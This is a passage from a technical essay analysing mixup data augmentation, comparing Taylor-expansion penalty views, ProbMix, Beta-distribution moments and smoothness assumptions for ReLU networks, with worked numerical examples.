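In the same setting, ordinary training gave 24.68% error, and adding the new term lowered it to 22.42%. Zou and colleagues take the gap between 22.42% and 20.23% as a sign that mixup's higher-order terms matter. The gap shows that mixup contributes something beyond the new term, but that could be R2 and R3. The 22.42% is also lower than mixup's own 23.03%, so here a single penalty that takes little compute and involves no blending reduced error more than mixup did.

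### Blending predictions instead of inputs

El-Laham, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025), in *Mixup Regularization*, take the blended input away altogether. Their method, ProbMix, runs the network on x_i and x_j separately and combines the two predicted distributions:

p̃(y) ∝ p(y | x_i)^λ · p(y | x_j)^(1−λ).

It then trains p̃ on the mixed label. For classification, they prove that this is the same as averaging the two logits with weights λ and 1−λ. For regression with a fixed noise level, it is the same as averaging the two predicted means. If the network is linear, averaging outputs and averaging inputs give the same result, so ProbMix is ordinary mixup.

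For any other network, the difference between the two methods comes from how far the output bends along the segment. Let

B = f(λx_i + (1−λ)x_j) − [λf(x_i) + (1−λ)f(x_j)].

ProbMix is mixup with B set to zero. Let e_i be the residual f(x_i) − y_i. The residual on a blend is then λe_i + (1−λ)e_j in ProbMix and λe_i + (1−λ)e_j + B in mixup. If the network fits every training label exactly, the squared-error loss is zero in ProbMix and half the average of B² in mixup. This mixup loss penalises departures from a straight line, averaged over whole segments, and contains no derivatives. Any network that fits all the labels minimises the ProbMix loss with squared error, whatever its shape elsewhere.

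With cross-entropy, ProbMix still limits confidence. In the second view's two-point example, the ProbMix loss depends only on the network's logits at the two points. If these are −s and s, the loss equals the mixup loss of the line f(x) = sx, so it is also lowest at about s = 3.5. At that minimum, the network assigns a probability of about 97% to the correct label of each training point.

Part of what looks like a gradient penalty in mixup does not depend on the gradient. Expanding ProbMix in the same way as mixup gives R1 and R2 again, but with the actual difference f(x_j) − f(x_i) in place of its linear estimate ∇f(x_i)·(x_j − x_i), and with no R3. One part of mixup thus keeps the outputs at different examples from spreading too far apart, another part keeps the network close to linear between them, and R2 combines the two effects.

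El-Laham and colleagues tested the methods on eight small regression data sets and scored them by negative log-likelihood, which is low when the network gives high probability to the true values. Plain ProbMix had a better average score than plain mixup on all eight, although the variation between data splits was often larger than the gap. ProbMix also adds noise to the mixed labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate B. Still, dropping the constraint between examples did no visible harm on these problems. The bending penalty might matter more for images and text, which the paper leaves for future work.

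### What a truncated formula can still show

The first two views still serve their original purposes. Carratino and colleagues use the quadratic approximation to identify which known regularisers mixup combines, such as label smoothing and control of the input gradient, and the approximation can do this without matching the loss closely. Chidambaram and colleagues, who derive their classifier from the segments, describe their analysis as complementary to the penalty analyses. It gives the optimal classifier in closed form, while the penalties show which properties mixup encourages. Park and colleagues also used their expansion, with some success, to predict when CutMix would beat mixup.

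This defence works for properties that depend only on the average size and direction of the perturbations. Carratino and colleagues note that their formula holds for any joint perturbation of inputs and labels with the same covariance. Replacing mixup's perturbations with Gaussian noise of that covariance, added to the shrunken examples, would leave the quadratic approximation unchanged, although the noisy inputs would no longer lie on segments between examples. If a benefit of mixup survived this replacement, the quadratic formula could explain it; otherwise, its cause would lie in the terms that the formula leaves out.

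## How the Beta parameters set the size of the penalties

The parameter α enters the first view's formula only through E[t], the weight on R1, and E[t²], the weight on R2 and R3. A small α makes most blends nearly clean and weakens the penalties, but the second-order expansion still leaves out about the same fraction of mixup's effect.

### One number sets all three weights

Let v be the average of λ(1−λ) over the distribution the program draws λ from, not the reweighted one. The coin-flip argument from the first view gives E[t] = 2v and E[t²] = v. To second order, the mixup loss depends on the distribution only through v, which ranges from 0 (no mixing) to 1/4 (every blend is half and half).

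For λ drawn from Beta(α, β), multiplying the density by λ(1−λ) raises both exponents by one. So v is a ratio of two normalising constants:

v = B(α+1, β+1)/B(α, β) = αβ/((α+β)(α+β+1)).

For α = β this is α/(2(2α+1)). The Beta mixture in the lemma by Zhang, Deng and colleagues gives the same 2v and v.

Very different mixing schemes can have the same v, and therefore the same R1, R2 and R3. For example, Beta(0.2, 0.2) gives v = 1/14. A scheme that leaves five in seven pairs unmixed and blends the rest half and half also gives v = 2/7 × 1/4 = 1/14.

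A less artificial case is *RegMixup*, in which Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) train on the sum of the standard loss and the mixup loss. They criticize ordinary mixup because tuning it usually leads to α ≈ 0.2, where most blends only slightly perturb a clean image. With the standard loss added, they chose α = 10 or 20 by tuning, and most blends are then close to half and half. Halving the sum puts it on the same scale as an ordinary loss and gives L_std + ½(L_mix − L_std), which halves v. The second-order formula therefore gives RegMixup at α = 10 and 20 the same weights on R1, R2 and R3 as ordinary mixup at α ≈ 0.45 and 0.48.

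In practice, a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 reached 96.14% accuracy without mixing, 97.01% with mixup and 97.46% with RegMixup. The methods differed more in how well they separated CIFAR-10 images from house-number photographs. On a scale where 100 means perfect separation, ordinary training scored 96.0, mixup 87.5 and RegMixup 96.7. The comparison doesn't match mixup and RegMixup on v, so some of the gap may come from strength alone.

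The value of v also matters outside Taylor expansions. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) blends pairs of target vectors that a teacher model supplies for the same query. The covariance of the blended targets depends on the distribution of λ only through v, and it shrinks as v grows. Without mixing, v is 0. It rises to 0.20 for Beta(2, 2), 0.23 for Beta(5, 5) and 0.25 when every blend is a midpoint.

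### Higher orders

The shape of the distribution first matters at third order. For one blend, the average of t^k is λ(1−λ)^k + (1−λ)λ^k. Writing u for λ(1−λ), this is u − 2u² for k = 3, so

E[t³] = v − 2E[u²].

The scheme with two midpoints in seven has E[t³] = 0.036, against 0.046 for Beta(0.2, 0.2).

For Beta(α, α), the step t follows Beta(α, α+1). Each extra factor of t raises the first exponent of the density by one, which changes the normalising constant by a simple ratio. The moments are therefore

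E[t^k] = (α/(2α+1)) · ((α+1)/(2α+2)) · … · ((α+k−1)/(2α+k)).

| α | E[t] | E[t²] | E[t³] | E[t⁴] |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.027 | 0.020 |
| 0.2 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.046 | 0.034 |
| 0.4 | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.070 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.100 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.114 | 0.071 |
| ∞ | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 |

At α = 0.2, the average step is 1/7. If every step had that length, the average squared step would be 1/49, or about 0.020. The true value is 3.5 times as large because the steps are a mixture of tiny and long ones.

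The smaller α is, the more slowly the moments fall from left to right. At α = 0.1, E[t⁴] is 24% of E[t], while for midpoints it is 12.5%. As α goes to 0, the first factor in the product approaches α and the others approach 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, which multiply to 1/k. So

E[t^k] ≈ α/k for small α.

Every order shrinks in proportion to α, so none shrinks faster than the first. If mixup instead took steps of a fixed short length ε, the k-th moment would be ε^k, and reducing ε would shrink the higher orders much faster than the first. Bishop's small noise has this property, which the expansion relies on.

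### Rare long steps

A typical blend at α = 0.2 is nearly clean, as Pinto and colleagues say. Two-thirds of draws have λ within 0.1 of 0 or 1, but the other third contribute 85% of v. In the single-label form, 73% of E[t²] comes from steps that go more than halfway to the partner.

For very small α, the probability that a step falls between two lengths a and b is about α·ln(b/a), as long as a is not tiny. Halving α therefore halves the number of steps longer than 0.1 without shortening them. Their average length stays near 0.39. (The rare steps close to 1 also cause the infinite coefficient in the simplified formula for generalised linear models.)

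An exact formula separates how much mixing there is from where along the segment it acts. As before, let ψ_ij(t) be the loss at a step t from x_i towards x_j, with the label y_i. Its increase from the starting point is t times the slope of the chord,

c_ij(t) = [ψ_ij(t) − ψ_ij(0)]/t.

The density of t is proportional to t^(α−1)(1−t)^α. Multiplying it by t gives t^α(1−t)^α, which is Beta(α+1, α+1) apart from a constant, and that constant is E[t]. Therefore

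L_mix = L_std + E[t] · (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j E_{s∼Beta(α+1, α+1)}[ c_ij(s) ].

The formula uses no Taylor expansion. Its weight E[t] sets the strength of mixup, and s is the point on the segment where it measures the chord. Greenewald and colleagues note that the reweighted Beta distribution leans towards 1 for every α, so the steps lean towards 0. Weighting each step by its length exactly cancels this lean, which makes s symmetric about 1/2 for every α. On average, mixup's penalty therefore measures the loss halfway along the segment, even when α is small.

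As α goes to 0, E[t] approaches α and s becomes uniform, so for small α

L_mix ≈ L_std + α · (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j ∫₀¹ [ψ_ij(t) − ψ_ij(0)]/t dt.

This limit doesn't use derivatives of the network, so the network can have kinks. The integral is finite as long as the loss doesn't jump or rise extremely steeply right at a training point. Replacing ψ by its Taylor series recovers the moments α/k, but the integral is also well defined in cases where the series is not.

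The two-point example from the first view has training points at −1 and 1, f(x) = 2x and cross-entropy. The table compares R1 + R2 + R3 with the exact difference between the mixup loss and the standard loss.

| α | Exact difference | R1 + R2 + R3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.0057 | 0.0044 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.064 |
| 1 | 0.193 | 0.149 |
| ∞ | 0.283 | 0.224 |

The penalties account for 76% to 80% of the difference at every α, and the share is lowest as α goes to 0. The absolute error vanishes in that limit only because the whole effect of mixup does.

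The second view has the same problem in a milder form. For small α, the mean shrinkage 1−θ̄ is about 0.69α, and Carratino and colleagues' variances σ² and γ² are each about 0.19α. The third moment of 1−θ is about 0.07α, so it also shrinks only in proportion to α. The coefficients 0.69, 0.19 and 0.07 fall faster than 1, 1/2, 1/3 because folding limits each step to half the segment. In the two-point example, the second view's approximation captures 98% of the difference at α = 1 and about 94% in the limit of small α.

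### Does the first-order term dominate?

E[t²] is always half of E[t], so as α goes to 0, the weights on the first-order and second-order terms vanish at the same rate. Changing α therefore doesn't affect how R1 compares with R2 and R3, and whether the first-order term dominates depends on the network and the data. MixupE strengthens only the first-order term because Zou and colleagues expect it to dominate when t is small. They observe that their added term vanishes as α goes to 0, as mixup does.

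Linear least squares on centred data is an extreme case, because R1 is exactly zero at the least-squares solution while R2 is positive for every α. In the two-point example, R1 is slightly larger than R2 but makes up only about 41% of the exact difference, and these proportions again hardly change with α.

A linear model with cross-entropy shows when the order reverses. Suppose that the inputs are centred, that the model classifies every training point correctly and that every output is either s or −s. Each correct label then has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and

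R1 = E[t]·(1−p)s,

R2 = E[t]·p(1−p)s²/2.

The ratio R2/R1 is ps/2, which exceeds 1 once s is above about 2.2, or p above about 90%. In this simple model, the first-order term is therefore larger only while the predictions are still fairly uncertain. MixupE's gains may have other causes, but a small step can't justify strengthening the first-order term.

### Asymmetric Beta distributions

For a fixed sum α + β, v is largest when the two parameters are equal, so moving the mean of λ away from 1/2 weakens mixup. Beta(4, 1) has a mean of 0.8 and v = 2/15, the same v as Beta(0.57, 0.57). The first distribution rises steadily towards 1 and the second peaks at both ends, but their third moments are also close (0.086 and 0.083). With random pairs, the extra parameter adds little, since every asymmetric distribution has an exact symmetric equivalent.

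The two Beta parameters have separate effects when the mixed images have fixed roles. *XMixup* (2020) trains a network for a new task by blending images from that task with auxiliary images from its original training set, using λ from Beta(α, 1) as the new task's share. Swapping the roles would change the method, because the network is tested on the new task. As α increased, accuracy rose smoothly to a maximum and then fell gradually as the method approached ordinary fine-tuning.

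*Enhancing Protein Representation Learning via Manifold Restore Mixing* (2026) also gives the two samples in each blend fixed roles, one original and one augmented. It avoids small α because one of the two would then dominate nearly every blend. It starts with two unequal parameters above 1 and changes them after every pass through the data, so that the blends go from easy to hard.

Researchers do not agree on which shape is better. *Counterfactual Adversarial Learning with Representation Interpolation* (2021), which blends internal representations, found that distributions peaking at both ends usually worked better than those peaking in the middle. It also found that a mean close to 1 helped when the data set was small. Its explanation is that examples in a large data set lie closer together, so there is less to gain from searching near each one.

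### Choosing α

The best reported values of α vary by a factor of more than 100, but the corresponding average steps vary by a factor of only about 3.5.

| Task | Best α | E[t] | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spoken commands | 0.2 | 0.14 | Zou and colleagues |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 and CoAtNet-0 | 0.4 | 0.22 | Zou and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 20% of labels random | 8 | 0.47 | Zhang and colleagues |
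| CIFAR-10, 50% or 80% of labels random | 32 | 0.49 | Zhang and colleagues |

Stronger mixing works better when some training labels are wrong. Zhang and colleagues expected this, because a network finds it harder to memorise a random label when it rarely sees the labelled image unmixed. *SelectMix* (2025), which mixes each image with a selectively chosen partner, tested five values of α on versions of CIFAR-10 with real annotators' mistakes, and α = 1 was best on all of them. On the version with the most mistakes, accuracy with α = 0.1 peaked at 87.9% but fell to 78.1% by the end of training, while accuracy with α = 1 peaked at 90.5% and ended at 90.2%.

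Mixup can't get much stronger beyond α = 2, since E[t] is already 0.4 and can't exceed 0.5. Raising α further mainly removes nearly clean images from training. Networks underfit ImageNet at large α, but Zhang and colleagues found that networks trained only on midpoints still fitted the real CIFAR-10 images very well. They conjecture that larger networks would tolerate larger α. In the three-point example from Chidambaram and colleagues, a large α makes the trained classifier fail.

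Mixing only at midpoints can still work well in some settings. *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup* (2022) fixes λ at 1/2 because this makes the loss easier to analyse, and proves that minimisers of this loss learn all the useful features in the data equally. In experiments, midpoint mixup clearly beat ordinary training and came close to well-tuned ordinary mixup, though the paper doesn't present it as a better method.

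Results depend less on α in other sweeps. *GradMix* (2025), a method for networks that learn new classes over time, tried α = 0.4, 1 and 2. Average accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 54.8%, 54.6% and 54.3%, but on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it fell from 40.5% to 38.6% and 37.2%. *SFTMix* (2024) used mixup to train a Llama language model on instructions. It found that α = 0.5 was best and that results were stable from 0.2 but declined near 0.1 and 1. It attributes both declines to a Beta distribution that is too flat, which can explain only the one near 1. At α = 0.1 the distribution has sharp peaks at 0 and 1 and v is small, so weak mixing is the more likely cause.

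These comparisons suggest searching over the average step E[t] instead of α. Inverting the formula gives α = E[t]/(1 − 2E[t]), so steps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 correspond to α of about 0.13, 0.33, 0.75 and 2. A search at α = 2, 8 and 32 covers E[t] only from 0.40 to 0.49. Applying mixup to a random half of the batches halves E[t], so an α taken from one recipe may be too strong in a recipe that mixes more often, or too weak in one that mixes less often.

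The average step also depends on the number of images in each blend. Bassam and colleagues assemble several images into one picture, with area shares drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, and raise α from 0.1 to 0.5 during training. With K images, the average step is (K−1)α/(Kα+1), where the step is now the total share of the images mixed into the original. With four images, it rises from 0.21 to 0.50, which is the upper limit for two images.

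*Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) blends training images with images from outside the task so that the network learns to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Larger α improved the network's classification accuracy but made it worse at detecting unfamiliar images. The paper leaves the best α for detection as an open question and recommends tuning it for each application.

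### Learning the distribution

Several methods try to avoid the search by learning the amount of mixing. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) treats optimising the mixing ratio as a separate family of mixup research. Learning the ratio is delicate because, once a network fits its training examples, moving an input towards a partner while keeping its label usually raises the loss. The average chord slope in the exact formula is then positive, so a program that adjusted α only to lower the training loss would drive E[t] to zero and switch mixup off.

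*Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* (2025) learns a normal distribution over log α in its CutMix version, and adds a penalty that grows as this distribution moves away from a prior centred on the starting value. The prior is wide, with a standard deviation of 2, so α can change by a factor of about seven within one standard deviation.

*Single-channel speech enhancement using learnable loss mixup* (2023) replaces the Beta distribution with a learned function that turns a uniform random number into λ. It does this because gradients can flow through the function but not through a random draw from a Beta distribution whose parameters don't appear in the loss. A suitable function can produce any distribution of λ. By the formula for v, however, the learned distribution affects the second-order terms only through a single number. The rest of its shape affects only the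 higher-order terms.

*Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) changes the second-order penalties by setting the Beta parameter separately for each pair, mixing similar examples more strongly than dissimilar ones. Each pair then has its own v, which moves inside the sum over partners, so distant partners count for less in the spread matrix S_i of R2 and R3. On the two-moons data, where ordinary mixup blends examples across the gap between the crescents, this recovered the accuracy that ordinary mixup had lost and gave more meaningful confidence scores.

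## What the derivation assumes about the smoothness of the network

The penalties R1, R2 and R3 use only the network's slope and curvature at the training points. They describe mixup accurately if those derivatives also predict the loss further along each segment, which depends on how smooth the network is. The single-label form and Theorem 1 of Carratino and colleagues are exact and need no smoothness, so they hold even for networks with kinks or jumps. The Taylor expansion does need smoothness, and the papers assume much less of it than an accurate expansion requires.

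### What each paper assumes

| Result | Assumption | Remainder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lemma 3.1 of Zhang, Deng and colleagues | h and f are twice differentiable | t²φ(t), where φ(t) goes to 0 as t does |
| Extensions by Park and colleagues and Greenewald and colleagues | The same | The same kind |
| Theorem 2 of Carratino and colleagues | The loss is twice continuously differentiable, and f is twice differentiable | None, because the theorem describes the quadratic approximation itself |
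| Theorem 1 of Zou and colleagues | f is K times differentiable | Two remainders, which both go to 0 as t does |

The conditions on the loss are harmless, since cross-entropy and squared error have derivatives of every order. The conditions on f are more demanding.

As the first view noted, Lemma 3.1 puts no bound on t²φ(t) for steps as long as mixup's.

Taylor's formula with an integral remainder shows what the expansion leaves out. As before, ψ(t) is the loss at a step t from x_i towards x_j, with the label y_i. Then

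t²φ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ (t − s)[ψ″(s) − ψ″(0)] ds.

The remainder is therefore small if the second derivative of the loss stays close to its starting value all the way to t. (The proof by Zou and colleagues gives a different formula, with an integral over the whole real line. That isn't Taylor's formula, and it is infinite even for some linear functions.)

### A bound that would justify stopping at second order

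Suppose that the third derivative of ψ is never larger than M in size on the segment. Then ψ″(s) differs from ψ″(0) by at most Ms, and the integral is at most

∫₀ᵗ (t − s)Ms ds = Mt³/6.

Averaging over t gives an error of at most M·E[t³]/6. At α = 1, E[t³] is 0.1, so the bound is M/60, and at α = 0.2 the bound is about M/130. None of the theorems in the table includes such a bound, which would need an assumption about third derivatives.

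The chain rule shows what M depends on. With g(t) = f(x_i + td), where d = x_j − x_i,

ψ‴ = h‴(g)g′³ + 3h″(g)g′g″ + (h′(g) − y_i)g‴.

For a linear network, only the first term remains. With two-class cross-entropy, h‴ is p(1−p)(1−2p), which is at most 0.096 in absolute value, so M is at most 0.096 times the cube of the absolute difference between the two logits. Doubling every logit makes the bound eight times as large.

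The effect appears in the two-point example from the first view, where the training points are −1 with label 0 and 1 with label 1, the network is f(x) = sx, the loss is cross-entropy and α = 1. A point blended with itself has no error, so averaging over all pairs halves the bound.

| Slope s | L_mix − L_std | R1 + R2 + R3 | Error | Bound on the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.122 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
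| 2 | 0.193 | 0.149 | 0.043 | 0.051 |
| 3.5 | 0.244 | 0.092 | 0.152 | 0.275 |

At s = 1 the penalties account for 96% of mixup's effect, and the bound guarantees that they account for most of it. At s = 3.5, where the exact mixup loss is lowest, they account for 38%. The bound there is larger than the whole effect, so it doesn't guarantee that the penalties account for any of it. The expansion gets worse even though the network is linear and cross-entropy is infinitely differentiable, because training moves the logits at the two points further apart.

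### Kinks in ReLU networks

A ReLU unit passes on its input when the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. LeJeune, Balestriero and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Rugosity Regularization via Data Augmentation*, describe what this does to a whole network. The units divide the input space into regions, and within each region the network is a linear function plus a constant:

f(x) = A[x]x + b[x],

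where A[x] and b[x] depend only on the region that contains x. Within a region the Hessian is zero. At the border between two regions, the slope jumps and the Hessian does not exist.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and a training point almost never lies exactly on a border between its linear regions. The proof of Lemma 3.1 uses derivatives only at the training points, so the lemma still applies and gives R3 = 0. But the network bends only at the borders between regions, so R3 does not measure any of its bending.

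An exact formula shows where the missing curvature goes. Let the segment from x_i to x_j cross borders at s_1, s_2 and so on, and let J_k be the jump in the slope g′ at s_k. Integrating the slope of the loss along the segment gives

ψ(t) = ψ(0) + tψ′(0) + ∫₀ᵗ (t − s)h″(g(s))g′(s)² ds + Σ_{s_k < t} (t − s_k)(h′(g(s_k)) − y_i)J_k.

The integral corresponds to R2, but uses the slope along the whole segment instead of only at its start. The sum corresponds to R3 and also multiplies a prediction error by a change of slope, but it evaluates both at the kinks. At α = 1, averaging over t gives a kink at s the weight (1 − s)³/3, so a kink a quarter of the way along the segment has a weight of 0.14, and one three-quarters of the way along has a weight of 0.005.

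LeJeune and colleagues also needed a measure of curvature that works for piecewise linear networks. They replaced the Hessian with a finite difference, the change in A[x] over a small step divided by the length of the step, and called this measure rugosity, or roughness. They trained image classifiers with and without ordinary augmentation (small shifts and mirror images). For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, augmentation cut the roughness around the training images from 0.43 to 0.10, while the size of the slope hardly changed (105.0 to 107.3). A training method can therefore change how much a piecewise linear network bends, even though the network's Hessian is zero almost everywhere.

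They also found that a plain convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without augmentation had a roughness of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ around the training images and 0.10 around the test images. The network is almost perfectly linear near the training images, where the penalties are evaluated, but more curved near the test images.

### A ramp that the expansion prefers to a straight line

The problem can be serious enough to reverse the ranking of two networks. Take the training points x = 0 with label 0 and x = 1 with label 1, let h(f) = f²/2, so that the loss is f²/2 − yf, and let α = 1. The two candidates are the line f(x) = x and the ramp

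f(x) = ReLU(2x − 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 1.5),

which is 0 up to x = 0.25, rises steadily to 1 at x = 0.75, and stays there. Both fit the two labels exactly, so both have a standard loss of (0 − 1/2)/2 = −0.250.

For the line, R1 = 0 because the prediction errors at the training points are zero, and R3 = 0 because the line has no curvature. The average of (x_j − x_i)² over partners is 1/2 for each point, and E[t²] = 1/6, so R2 = 1/24. The expansion gives −0.250 + 0.042 = −0.208. For the ramp, the slope and curvature are zero at both training points, so every penalty is zero and the expansion gives −0.250, which is lower than the line's value.

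The true mixup loss is the average loss over all blends. Half of all pairs blend the two different points. For these pairs, at α = 1, the input x is uniform between 0 and 1 and its label is also x. The average of f(x)²/2 − xf(x) is then −0.167 for the line and −0.156 for the ramp. The other half blend a point with itself and have an average loss of −0.250 for either network. The mixup loss is therefore −0.208 for the line and −0.203 for the ramp, so the line's loss is lower by 0.005. The expansion gives a gap eight times as large in favor of the ramp.

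The expansion is inaccurate because 56% of the steps are longer than 0.25 and leave the flat stretch where the derivatives are zero. The exact formula for kinks accounts for the difference. For a pair of different points, the slope between the kinks adds 0.104 to the average loss and the kinks subtract 0.010, for a total of 0.094, compared with 0.083 for the line.

Expanding around the shrunken points, as in the second view, helps with the ramp but not in general. At α = 1 the shrunken inputs are 0.125 and 0.875, and their labels have the same values. The ramp is flat there too, but its outputs of 0 and 1 no longer match the labels, so its score gets worse. Neither expansion detects the dip in a third network, a zigzag that follows the line up to x = 0.25, falls to 0 at x = 0.5 and climbs back to the line at x = 0.75.

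| Network | Standard loss | Expansion at the original points | Expansion at the shrunken points | True mixup loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line | −0.250 | −0.208 | −0.208 | −0.208 |
| Ramp | −0.250 | −0.250 | −0.188 | −0.203 |
| Zigzag | −0.250 | −0.208 | −0.208 | −0.198 |

The zigzag has the same value, slope and curvature as the line at all four expansion points, so each expansion gives the same result for both. The zigzag's true mixup loss, however, is the highest of the three.

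Changing α doesn't fix this. As α goes to 0, the mixup loss exceeds the standard loss by about 0.141α for the ramp and 0.125α for the line, while the penalties on the ramp stay at zero. At the other extreme, every blend is a midpoint, as in *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup*. The ramp and the line then have the same mixup loss because both pass through 0.5 at x = 0.5, but the expansion still gives the ramp a lower loss.

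### Why small noise can ignore the kinks

Kinks matter much less when the noise is small and random. *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection* (2022) adds Gaussian noise of size σ to a model's weights and extends the Taylor argument to piecewise smooth models, such as ReLU networks. If the weights start inside one piece, the probability that the noise moves them into another falls exponentially as σ shrinks, while the output grows at most like a power of the distance moved. The contribution from the other pieces therefore vanishes much faster than the penalty.

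This argument fails for mixup because a smaller α makes long steps rarer but not shorter. For small α, the probability of a step past the ramp's first kink is about 1.4α. As α decreases, this probability shrinks no faster than mixup's whole effect, so the kinks never become negligible.

Some related methods are closer to the small-noise case than mixup is. In the expansion of *S²-FracMix*, the coefficient for fractal patterns of strength λ is λ²/3, the mean square of a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and λ. At λ = 0.2, the paper's best setting, the mean square is 0.013 and the mean cube is 0.002. For mixup at α = 0.2, the mean square of the step is 0.071 and the mean cube is 0.046. The third-order term therefore has far more weight relative to the second-order term in mixup than in *S²-FracMix*.

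### The assumption that f(x) = ∇f(x)·x

The simplest two-class form of R1 relies on the identity f(x) = ∇f(x)·x. Zhang, Deng and colleagues assume it in Theorem 3.3, their robustness result for neural networks, and MixupE's extra term depends on it too.

The identity holds for ReLU networks without bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number u multiplies the output by u as well, so f(ux) = uf(x). Differentiating with respect to u at u = 1 gives the identity. (Carratino and colleagues state the scaling rule for every real u. It fails for negative u, since ReLU(−1) is 0 and not −1, but their test-time correction only needs positive factors.)

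Networks in practice usually have biases. In the notation of LeJeune and colleagues, ∇f(x)·x then equals f(x) − b[x], so the identity ∇f(x)·x = f(x) is off by b[x]. For example, the ramp has output 1 and slope 0 at x = 1, so ∇f(x)·x is 0 rather than 1.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues write their network without biases, so their theorem is consistent. Zou and colleagues say the identity holds for ReLU networks in general, but two of their three ImageNet networks use batch normalisation, which typically adds a learned offset that works like a bias. The third, a vision transformer, normally uses a smooth activation that doesn't obey the scaling rule. For these networks, MixupE's extra term isn't a close substitute for R1.

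Removing the biases doesn't rule out the ramp. Give each input a second coordinate that is always 1, so that the training points become (0, 1) and (1, 1), and let

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂) − ReLU(2x₁ − 1.5x₂).

This network has no biases and satisfies the identity. Between the two points it is the same ramp as before, so the expansion again gives −0.250 and the true mixup loss is again −0.203.

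These inputs aren't centred. If their mean were at the origin, the scaling rule would make the network exactly linear from each training point to the mean. Its slope in that direction would be −f(x_i), so R2 couldn't vanish where the output isn't zero. Centring would therefore exclude the flat ramp, but it wouldn't make the expansion accurate, because the segment between two examples usually misses the mean and the network can still have kinks along it.

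### Smooth activations

An obvious fix is to use a smooth activation function. *SmoothHess* (2023), which studies how pairs of input features interact, describes a common way to get second derivatives for a ReLU network, which is to replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, log(1 + e^(βz))/β. SoftPlus rounds off the kink, and a larger β brings it closer to ReLU. Then f has derivatives of every order, and all the theorems in the table apply.

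Smoothing the network doesn't necessarily improve the approximation, though. If SoftPlus with β = 20 replaces both ReLUs in the ramp, the slope at the training points is about 0.0001 and the curvature about 0.004, so the penalties are still practically zero and the expansion still gives −0.250. The true mixup loss is −0.204, which is still worse than the line's −0.208. The third derivative of the loss exceeds 300 near the second kink, so the error bound for a pair of different points is above 5, although no loss in this example exceeds 1/2 in absolute value.

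*Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) finds a similar pattern in the curvature of a network's output with respect to its weights. In a ReLU network, almost none of this curvature is visible at any single point, because it is concentrated at the boundaries between the linear pieces. With a version of the smooth activation GELU whose sharpness is β, the curvature is large only within a distance of about 1/β from those boundaries, so the curvature at a training point farther away still reveals little about the kink.

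SmoothHess averages the network's output over Gaussian noise around the input and takes the Hessian of that average, which is not zero for ReLU networks. R3 could use this Hessian instead of the ordinary one. However, the noise would have to reach about 0.25 from the training points to pick up the ramp's kinks, and the result would then describe the network's average behaviour over that distance rather than at the training point alone.

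### Closer partners

Halving the distance to the partner cuts the bound to an eighth if the derivatives of the network stay the same, because each term in ψ‴ contains the step vector d three times. Greenewald and colleagues' k-mixup shortens segments by pairing nearby points, but their version of the lemma has the same kind of remainder, so it doesn't prove that shorter segments help.

The gain is also uneven across pairs. In clustered data some pairs still join different clusters, and Greenewald and colleagues prove that for large batches the segments between them run between the facing edges of the two clusters. These segments are then about as long as the gap is wide, and a larger batch can't make them shorter than the gap. If the clusters are different classes, the network has to change its prediction somewhere in the gap, so it is most likely to bend on these segments. In the ramp example,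 larger batches can't shorten the segments because each point has only one other point to pair with.

Blending each example only with its nearest neighbour in the batch would avoid these long segments. Greenewald and colleagues argue against this because it would produce no pairs across clusters and give the network no information about the space between them. The expansion would be more accurate only because training would have lost the blends that make the network change smoothly from one class to another.

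### Large perturbations followed by a linear layer

Carratino and colleagues say that their approximation is good only for small perturbations, but that it often remains valid for large ones if a linear layer follows. They cite the appendix of the dropout paper by Wei and colleagues for the second claim.

Wei and colleagues note that dropout can change each number in a hidden layer by as much as its own size. But the next layer computes weighted sums of many such numbers, and the independent changes partly cancel. Suppose the hidden layer has d numbers, all the numbers and weights are 1, and dropout removes each number with probability 1/2 and doubles the rest. The sum is d without dropout, and the standard deviation of the change is √d. With d = 10,000, the typical change in the sum is 100, or 1%, although every number has changed by 100%. The rest of the network therefore receives only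 a small perturbation, which makes the expansion plausible from there on. The formula also stays the same, because a linear layer doesn't alter the terms of a Taylor expansion.

Wei and colleagues state two conditions for this argument. The changes must be independent and average to zero, and the weights must be well aligned with the numbers they multiply, so that the terms of the sum do not cancel.

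Mixup fails the condition on independence. Its step changes every coordinate by the same fraction t of the distance to the partner. If Z is the matrix of weights in the first layer, then

Z(x_i + t(x_j − x_i)) = Zx_i + t(Zx_j − Zx_i).

When mixup moves an input a fraction t of the way from one image to another, a linear layer's output moves the same fraction of the way between the outputs for those images. If a weighted sum is 10,000 for a cat and 0 for a dog, moving from the cat toward the dog with t = 0.3 lowers it by 3,000, however many pixels contribute. The change is small only for sums that are nearly the same for both images, and those are of little use for telling the images apart. Expanding around the shrunken points makes the average perturbation zero, but the coordinates still move together.

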